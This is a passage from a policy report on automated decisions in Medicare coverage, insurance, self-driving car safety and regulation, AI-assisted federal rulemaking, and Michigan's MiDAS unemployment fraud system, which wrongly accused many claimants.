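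No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Federal Medicare law overrode several of the families' claims, but a judge allowed the ones based on the insurance contract to proceed. That contract promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians, and on how it paid, evaluated and disciplined coordinators, but not the source code or data. Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

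One of the plaintiffs' theories treats human judgement as part of what members paid for. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for the review it had promised. On that theory, members could have a claim even if their own care was never cut short. A similar case against the insurer Cigna could be larger, since the plaintiffs want to represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

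### WISeR: paying companies to find unnecessary care

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company assigned to each state. The pilot covers 13 types of treatment that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

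CMS had some reason to suspect waste. Research by KFF, a health policy organisation, found that average spending per use of skin substitutes (wound coverings) rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. These products accounted for 83% of spending on the services in the pilot. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out that prior authorisation does not directly affect prices, and that CMS has changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide. Savings from the pilot itself may therefore be modest at first.

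According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies can receive a payment when they refuse a request that does not meet Medicare's existing criteria, but they receive nothing for approving one. CMS calculates the payment from average regional spending on the treatment, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and speed.

Several rules are meant to stop companies from refusing care too readily. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, though that clinician works for the company that profits from it. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, and loses it if the refusal is overturned. A company that wrongly refuses a persistent doctor will therefore lose money. But if the doctor or patient gives up, the company earns as much from a wrong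 refusal as from a right one, unless CMS catches it in an audit.

Use of the targeted treatments fell in the pilot's first six months, by 15.0% for spinal steroid injections and 19.5% for the other treatments. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports these figures from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the fall.

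Neprash says they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the pilot introduced prior authorisation and the software together. Human reviewers with the same forms might have produced the same fall. Some of the fall may come from inconvenience rather than refusal, since Medicare will also record a saving if patients skip injections because of the extra trips and forms. *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, from CBS News, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who lives two and a half hours from the clinic. He had to make two trips to get one injection, and did not go back when the clinic asked him to fill out another form in person.

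The companies had about six months to prepare, and many struggled. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for them, show that within the first three months CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials in Texas estimated that only 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt. The Texas company, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. That can be consistent with the 62% figure, because a request the software does not approve goes to a person, who may refuse it.

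CMS has since let doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80% skip the process for a year from June, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding. Senate Republicans defeated a separate attempt by Democrats to end the pilot. CMS's internal documents show that the agency plans to add more services to it.

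### Speed, price and consistency

Insurers' best argument for automation is speed. Some Medicare Advantage insurers told CMS that they could approve treatments with very clear criteria almost instantly (*Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services*, 2025). A patient loses nothing if no doctor reads a request that software has approved. But the benefit depends on how many requests the insurer lets the software approve, and insurers have a financial reason to limit the number. The Senate staff found that CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to maximise approvals and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases. In 2022 CVS also gave low priority to a plan to require fewer authorisations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

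Automation can save insurers a lot of money. CVS at first expected an AI system for managing nursing-facility spending to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save over $77 million in three years. It is less clear whether anyone else benefits. The senators' letter to UnitedHealth cites a projection that the government will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. Automation may not have caused that gap, but taxpayers are evidently not getting cheaper cover overall.

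Software applies a test more consistently than human reviewers do, but only within each insurer, because each chooses its own test. All Medicare Advantage plans must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, yet the 19 insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, while 16 smaller insurers denied 41% on average. Differences between their patients may explain part of this, but a patient's chances of approval still seem to depend a good deal on their insurer.

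### What supervisors require

Insurance supervisors have generally allowed automation and asked insurers to control it. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, which about half the states have since issued in some form. It states that existing law, including the ban on unfair discrimination, applies to decisions made with AI, and that insurers should have a written programme for managing its risks. Under the bulletin, insurers should consider how far people take part in the final decision when choosing controls, but a person does not have to make that decision. In 2026 twelve states began trying out an evaluation tool, a standard set of questions about which AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them and what data they rely on.

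Colorado went further by focusing on results. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, for example by race, and requires them to test for it. The state began with governance rules for life insurers and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. Its 2023 draft testing rule shows how insurers can test for racial discrimination when they don't record race. A life insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, compare approval rates and prices between groups, and investigate further if the gaps were large enough. Such testing can reveal a pattern that no underwriter would notice in a single file, but it would not help someone the system misjudged for reasons unrelated to race.

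In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates national supervisors in the EU, published an opinion on AI. It covers systems that the EU's AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as those for car insurance pricing or claims. The authority says insurers should match their controls to the risk, keep records, be able to explain results and arrange human oversight. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no new duties.

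State laws on medical care are stricter. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent judgement.

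These laws let software approve care but allow only people to refuse it, which makes sense because wrongful refusals harm patients. But UnitedHealth says that naviHealth already works this way. A physician's signature can still be a formality, especially if the physician's pay depends on agreeing with a prediction. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement addresses this problem more directly, though an inspector would need records of time spent and cases overturned to enforce it. State laws also have little effect on Medicare Advantage because federal rules take precedence. Those rules require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and CMS told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm's prediction could not by itself justify ending a stay.

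### Cheaper cover for automated driving

Car insurers can favour machines over human drivers through price alone. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half the usual rate for miles driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which the car reports. A Swiss Re study found far fewer claims against Waymo's taxis, but those are fully driverless. A person must still supervise Tesla's software, so evidence like this does not show that Lemonade's discount is the right size.

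A discount for automated driving makes human driving relatively more expensive, but whether human drivers' premiums rise depends on who stops driving. Suppose the 1,000 customers in the earlier example are motorists who each pay $1,250. If 400 low-risk drivers switch to automated cars and separate policies, the insurer must charge the remaining 600 about $1,583 each. If 400 high-risk drivers switch instead, the premium for the rest falls to about $917. High-risk drivers have more to gain from switching if the machine drives equally well for everyone, but they may also be less able to afford a new car. In either case, insurers that already price each driver separately would have less reason to change anyone's premium.

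If prices do rise, some people will give up driving even if no legislature bans it, and those with the least money will probably give up first. Most US states review car insurance rates, so a regulator could limit how much more insurers charge for human-driven miles than for automated ones. The owners of automated cars would then pay part of the cost of insuring people who still drive themselves.

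## Road safety: self-driving cars judged against human drivers

To license human drivers, governments have an examiner sit beside each learner, watch how they handle junctions and pedestrians, and pass or fail them. The United States has no such federal test for self-driving software. Its vehicle standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes and lights, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. The main public evidence that self-driving cars drive well is their aggregate crash rate per million miles.

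On that metric, the leading system does much better than people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 American cities, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. The software drives, though it can request help from a remote worker in unusual situations. It replaces ordinary drivers' judgement, and regulators then have to judge the software.

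### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo publishes crash statistics for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles there without a human driver. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone occurred at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers.

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes over the same distance (271.3 × 0.21). Waymo reports 55 fewer, a 95% reduction. That would leave about two crashes, but Waymo rounds its figures, and the city rates imply that it had three: two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. These were still the latest figures on its website in late November.

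People often don't report minor crashes, but a robotaxi's sensors record them. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. To build the human benchmark, it starts with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road in the comparison, which excludes freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights each district by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Otherwise, the benchmark could compare a fleet that drives mostly downtown with people driving in quiet suburbs.

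For injury crashes of any severity, Waymo also adjusts the human rate to include crashes not reported to police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of the total. With this adjustment, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower, so most of the gap does not depend on the adjustment.

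The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo counts its own crashes as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Only three cases are confirmed, so two more would cut the reduction from 95% to about 91%.

The human crash rate also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, because when two drivers collide, each of them has crashed. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting vehicles nearly doubles the human rate. Comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

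Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also covers everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it right for estimating what happens when taxis replace average driving, but a sober and attentive driver may be much safer than the benchmark. Researchers cannot calculate how much safer from the crash data, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

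### Evidence from insurers

Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims by third parties over about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains little of the difference, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

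The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers without relying on Waymo's benchmark. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers 2021 to 2024. The researchers took crash reports from several companies, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and judged which of the rest a person would probably have reported to the police. They put 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in this category. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

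Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The San Francisco result is surprising because Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are police-reportable may explain the weak result in San Francisco.

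None of this evidence covers self-driving cars in general. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not disclose their mileage. Other companies' cars have been in serious accidents. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knows. That seems right for the industry as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the IIHS results for Waymo on city streets in mild weather.

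### What the average leaves out

Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the type of crash. Its figures for crashes with any injury include these:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

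Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. This is probably because Waymo controls only one of the two cars. In the IIHS study, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026). Better software might reduce these collisions further, for example by braking earlier and more gently, but it can't control whether the driver behind is paying attention.

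Deaths are too rare for the death count alone to show that Waymo is safer than the average driver. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about 3.4 deaths, though this is only a rough guide because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos, none of them apparently Waymo's fault. Two of these, with one human death each, happened before July 2026. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a one in three chance of being involved in two deaths or fewer over that distance.

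Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, for the same reason. It points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Given the simulation and the serious-injury figures, Waymo's cars probably lead to fewer deaths than human drivers do, but Waymo ran the simulation itself to test its own software.

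Crash rates per mile also don't account for extra traffic. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. This is a nuisance on crowded streets, but it doesn't outweigh the safety benefit. If Waymo replaced human drivers and had a fifth of their injury crashes per mile, total mileage would have to grow fivefold to produce as many injury crashes.

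### Mistakes that a whole fleet shares

Crash statistics miss some dangerous behaviour. Streetsblog mentions Waymos that drove past school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children off, but a car that fails to stop changes the crash rate only if it hits a child. When a human driver ignores the rule, the drivers behind may still stop, whereas a software fault can make every car that runs the software repeat the mistake in the same situation until the company corrects it.

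Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because a company can correct a fault across its whole fleet at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, which requires looking at near misses and traffic violations as well as collisions.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed another shared weakness. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) describes how a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, sometimes several at one intersection, while human drivers honked and steered around them.

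No Waymo crashed, nobody was hurt, and the fleet got through more than 7,000 intersections without working traffic lights. Still, the incident shows a limit of human oversight. A small team can help many cars if they run into trouble at different times, but a blackout can cause problems for all of them at once. Human drivers didn't need a central team because each could decide what to do at an intersection. A bigger emergency, with fire engines using the same streets, could have ended worse.

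### How safe is safe enough?

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, treats self-driving cars as a question of public health. About 115 Americans died in crashes involving human drivers on the day of the San Francisco blackout, assuming it was an average day, and those deaths made no headlines. He argues that people judge machines against an idealised version of themselves, because nearly every driver believes they are better than average. He thinks that if Waymo's results hold up as it expands, the benefit could rival that of seat belts or the decline in smoking, which would mean that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo makes the same argument, citing a RAND Corporation model in which introducing slightly better-than-human cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

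Families for Safe Streets, which campaigns against traffic deaths and supports victims, wants a higher standard. Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, sets out the group's Gain and Guard Rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. The rule would require a self-driving system to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe than them in any operational design domain. A domain is a set of conditions for which engineers have built and tested the system, such as daytime driving in clear weather.

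The second requirement addresses the same problem as the rare cases in the hypothetical office of 1,000 decisions. Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles in dry weather and 5 million in rain, and human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in both. If the fleet has 2 crashes in dry weather and 8 in rain, its total is 10, compared with 100 for human drivers over the same miles. It would still fail the second requirement, because human drivers would have only 5 crashes in the rain.

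Whether Waymo would pass depends on which injuries the regulator counts. Ten times safer means a 90% reduction. Waymo exceeds that for serious injuries, but for injuries of all kinds it is between five and six times safer. The guard is harder to apply, because a narrow domain may have too few miles for a reliable comparison. If a regulator treated each city as a domain, Waymo would have failed in Austin on the IIHS figures, quite possibly by chance.

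The rule would also keep a system eight times safer than people off the road, even though every mile it took over from an average driver would carry an eighth of the risk. Conner replies that the present toll is a poor standard, much like judging a seat belt by whether it beats having none. He points to airlines, whose regulators test systems before those systems carry passengers and investigate accidents independently. He wants the same for self-driving cars, with staged certification, penalties for persistent traffic violations even if nobody gets hurt, and a compensation fund that pays victims up to a set amount without proof of fault. The certification and penalties would be valuable even if cars had to be less than ten times safer than human drivers.

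A proposal by New York state senator Luis Sepulveda would require a person behind the wheel of every vehicle for hire, engaged in driving, regardless of the safety statistics. In Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People*, an opinion piece hostile to the idea, Sepulveda says it would prevent the almost overnight loss of more than 100,000 jobs, many of them held by immigrants in his district. He also doubts that human drivers are less safe than self-driving cars, and mentions a Waymo that struck a child in California. The concern about jobs is serious, but the safety argument is weak because one collision is little evidence of how often self-driving cars crash. Sepulveda also suggests that Waymo pay for the disruption to workers, which could protect drivers' incomes without giving up the safety gain from self-driving cars.

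The safety figures could eventually support restricting human drivers rather than self-driving cars. At the benchmark rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has roughly a one in ten chance of being in a crash that seriously injures or kills somebody. At Waymo's rate, the chance would be well under one in a hundred. Part of the human driver's risk falls on people who never agreed to it, which is also why governments ban drunk driving.

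Waymo's record comes from taxis on city streets and does not show that software can replace people on a snowy mountain road. A ban on human driving would also hurt people who cannot afford a new car, and would take away a freedom that many value for its own sake. The federal government is not planning a ban, although some people may stop driving anyway because of insurance prices. In its September 2026 strategy, the Department of Transportation expects human-driven and automated vehicles to share the road for a long time, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*.

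### What the regulator can judge for itself

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, relies heavily on the companies it supervises for data. Since 2021 it has required them to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), concluded that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

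Crash reports can mislead when reporting requirements change. Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of that drop may come from a 2025 rule change, since companies previously had to report trivial incidents such as scraping the underside of a car while entering a parking lot. NHTSA also removed the zip code from its reporting form in 2025, which made it harder to compare crashes with local conditions, but restored it a few months later.

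Waymo chooses which outcomes to measure and calculates its own benchmark, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, so its errors are easier to find than if it published nothing. People still judge how much risk is acceptable, though most of them work for Waymo. The company decides whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, using its own tests and acceptance criteria, and does not treat the crash comparison as proof of that.

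Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead says that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the American benchmark easier to beat. The standard is also hard to check with crash statistics, because no database separates the miles driven by careful drivers from everyone else's. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but says it lacks the mileage data to turn that comparison into a crash rate. British officials will therefore need to judge how a careful driver would act in particular situations, as a driving examiner does.

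NHTSA is moving partly in the same direction. It is developing its first standard for how well an automated system drives and has run trials of intersection scenarios at a test site, according to ITHome's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was preparing requirements for how these vehicles behave, in response to mishaps. But NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a planned programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

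Better technology could also make human drivers safer. By Waymo's account, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. A 2024 rule would have required all new cars to meet a stricter standard for these brakes from September 2029. In November 2026 NHTSA postponed the deadline by two years because it doubted that manufacturers could comply in time, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. The agency may be right about the engineering, but the delay also worsens human drivers' safety record, which makes it easier for self-driving cars to outperform them.

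### Cars without steering wheels

American vehicle standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. They require, for example, a foot-operated brake pedal and a display that shows the driver which gear the car is in. A company that wants to leave out such equipment must ask NHTSA for an exemption. Transport Topics reported that General Motors ended work in 2024 on the Origin, a vehicle without some manual controls, partly because it did not know what the rules would allow.

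NHTSA began to change this in 2022, when it updated 13 standards on protecting people in a crash. In 2026 it proposed exceptions for vehicles without manual controls to the rules on gear displays, windshield wipers and defoggers, and tyre labels. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal, and in October it proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn-signal and hazard-light controls. On December 3, ITHome reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, expected final rules soon. Morrison had said in July that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

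Most of these changes are sensible, since a car with no driver does not need a gear display. The brake pedal is different because it lets a person override the software. In *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin points out that keeping the pedal could be dangerous because a passenger might press it by accident. In mortgage lending or insurance, a human override is supposed to protect people from the system's mistakes. In a car, a pedal within reach of a distracted passenger could well be a hazard itself, but that does not mean passengers should have no way to stop the car, and a well-placed emergency button would carry a different risk.

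Some vehicles without driver controls are already on the road. On July 30 NHTSA allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, to charge for rides in cars with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 such vehicles over two years, and says Zoox also needs state and local approval. Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation in September, the same week that Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin. Tesla had until October 30 to reply, and neither side has since announced a result. In the meantime, Tesla extended the service to Dallas and planned to start in Miami on December 10.

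### Drafting the rules with a language model

In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, intended to draft regulations with Google's language model, Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel. According to meeting notes, he said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

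At a demonstration for staff the month before, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. It produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, seemed to lack the actual legal text. Another employee understood that their job would be to proofread. Officials usually decide what a rule should do before they write it, and this would reverse that order. Someone who starts from a fluent draft may correct its mistakes without asking whether its basic approach is right.

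Faster drafting would still be useful. Rules can take years, and a company with a safe design may give up while it waits, as General Motors did. A model can also help with routine work. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the deputy transportation secretary, Steven Bradbury, said in July that AI was helping the department digest the tens of thousands of public comments it receives on complex rules. But a summary can omit the only comment that describes an unusual danger, so somebody needs to check what it leaves out.

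By January the department had used AI to draft one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but had not yet published it. ProPublica did not link Gemini to any of the proposals on self-driving cars. If the department uses Gemini for those, it will be drafting rules for Waymo with a product made by Waymo's sister company. There is no evidence that Gemini favours Waymo, but a regulator would normally avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

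An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated August 26, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a document that records a final decision. The policy does not specify how long the review should take or what the employee must check. It also has prompts and outputs deleted automatically after seven days, although staff must separately save anything that counts as an official record.

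Those records could matter in court. In May 2026 a federal court ruled against the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants, which government staff had selected by asking ChatGPT whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, explains that these exchanges helped prove a discriminatory motive. The government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's answers, but the court held officials responsible because they had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the results. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former officials warn that courts may also overturn rules made with AI. If the department has deleted the prompts, judges may find it harder to tell whether an official reasoned through a rule or just approved it.

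### Which steps would be hard to undo

Waymo could fairly easily reverse the switch to self-driving in its present fleet. The cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so if a serious fault appeared, the company could park them or put people in the driver's seat. The other changes vary in how far they have gone and in what it would take to reverse them.

| Change | Position in early December 2026 | What going back would involve |
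|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with manual controls | In service in 10 cities | Withdrawing permission or hiring drivers |
| Zoox cars without steering wheels | Allowed for up to 2,500 vehicles over two years | Ending the exemption and retiring or rebuilding the cars |
| General rules for cars without manual controls | Crash-protection rules changed in 2022, six further standards under revision | New rules, probably against opposition from manufacturers |
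| Fewer people who can drive | No evidence that robotaxis have caused this | Teaching people to drive again |

The general rules matter more than the Zoox exemption because they have no expiry date and no limit on numbers. Amazon hopes to build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year, and a company whose factory was designed for cars without steering wheels would have good reason to oppose any attempt to bring steering wheels back. By the time the vehicles wore out, cities might have fewer taxi drivers and less parking.

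A decline in driving skill would take longer to repair. Waymo's 271 million miles over almost six years are less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a single year, so the service can hardly have affected the number of licensed drivers. But if robotaxis became cheap everywhere, many young people might never learn to drive, and those who had learned would get less practice. The remaining drivers might then be worse than today's average, which would lower the human benchmark and make it harder to justify a return to human driving.

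The regulator could lose skills sooner. Between January 2025 and ProPublica's report, the Department of Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers. AI did not necessarily cause these losses, which came during wider cuts to the federal workforce. But writing transport rules takes knowledge of engineering, statutes and past cases, and some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience. New staff who mostly check Gemini's drafts would have fewer chances to gain that knowledge.

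## Welfare fraud detection: Michigan's unemployment system and later programmes

Wrongful fraud accusations are harder to count than serious robotaxi mistakes, which usually cause a crash. When a benefit agency wrongly accuses an honest person, its records show one more fraud case, which looks like good work until somebody checks. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system with this weakness for almost two years.

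### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

Michigan was short of money when it ordered the system. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. It hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which went live in October 2013 and cost $47 million, according to Courthouse News.

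Under Michigan law, overpaid claimants have committed fraud only if they caused the overpayment by intentionally misstating or omitting information. Deciding this requires judging what the claimant knew and meant, and the agency's staff were cautious about doing so. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in one of the later lawsuits, quotes a contractor who recommended automation to reverse a culture where "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they considered it too punitive. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, had automated because underwriters were slow and predicted badly. Press reports put the job cuts around the launch of Michigan's system at about 400, roughly a third of the agency's staff, which left fewer people to deal with claimants who disputed a finding.

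MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. The agency asked employers to list a worker's earnings for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter, and if an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it by 13. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Averaging turns this into $400 a week for the whole quarter, so the claimant appears to have worked through nine weeks of benefits without reporting it. One claimant, Khadija Cole, got a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

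The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. MiDAS recorded intentional fraud for anyone who chose "I needed the money", even if they had denied intent in the first question. It did the same for anyone who said another person had filed the claim or reported for them.

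MiDAS also recorded fraud against anyone who failed to reply to its questions within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people may never have seen the questions. The system reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped claiming, sometimes at old addresses. Its emails told people to check their online accounts but did not mention fraud.

For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment. The agency could therefore demand $5,000 from someone it had overpaid by $1,000 if it called the mistake fraud, but only $1,000 if it called the mistake honest. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS sent the tax authorities a request for the claimant's tax refund, and the agency could then take money from the claimant's wages.

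### What the agency found when it checked

In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials in federal court, and in August the agency turned off automatic fraud findings. Staff then rechecked the old cases. In the first batch, the source of the best-known result, they found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The complete review appeared in August 2017 in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

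| Review | How the agency first decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
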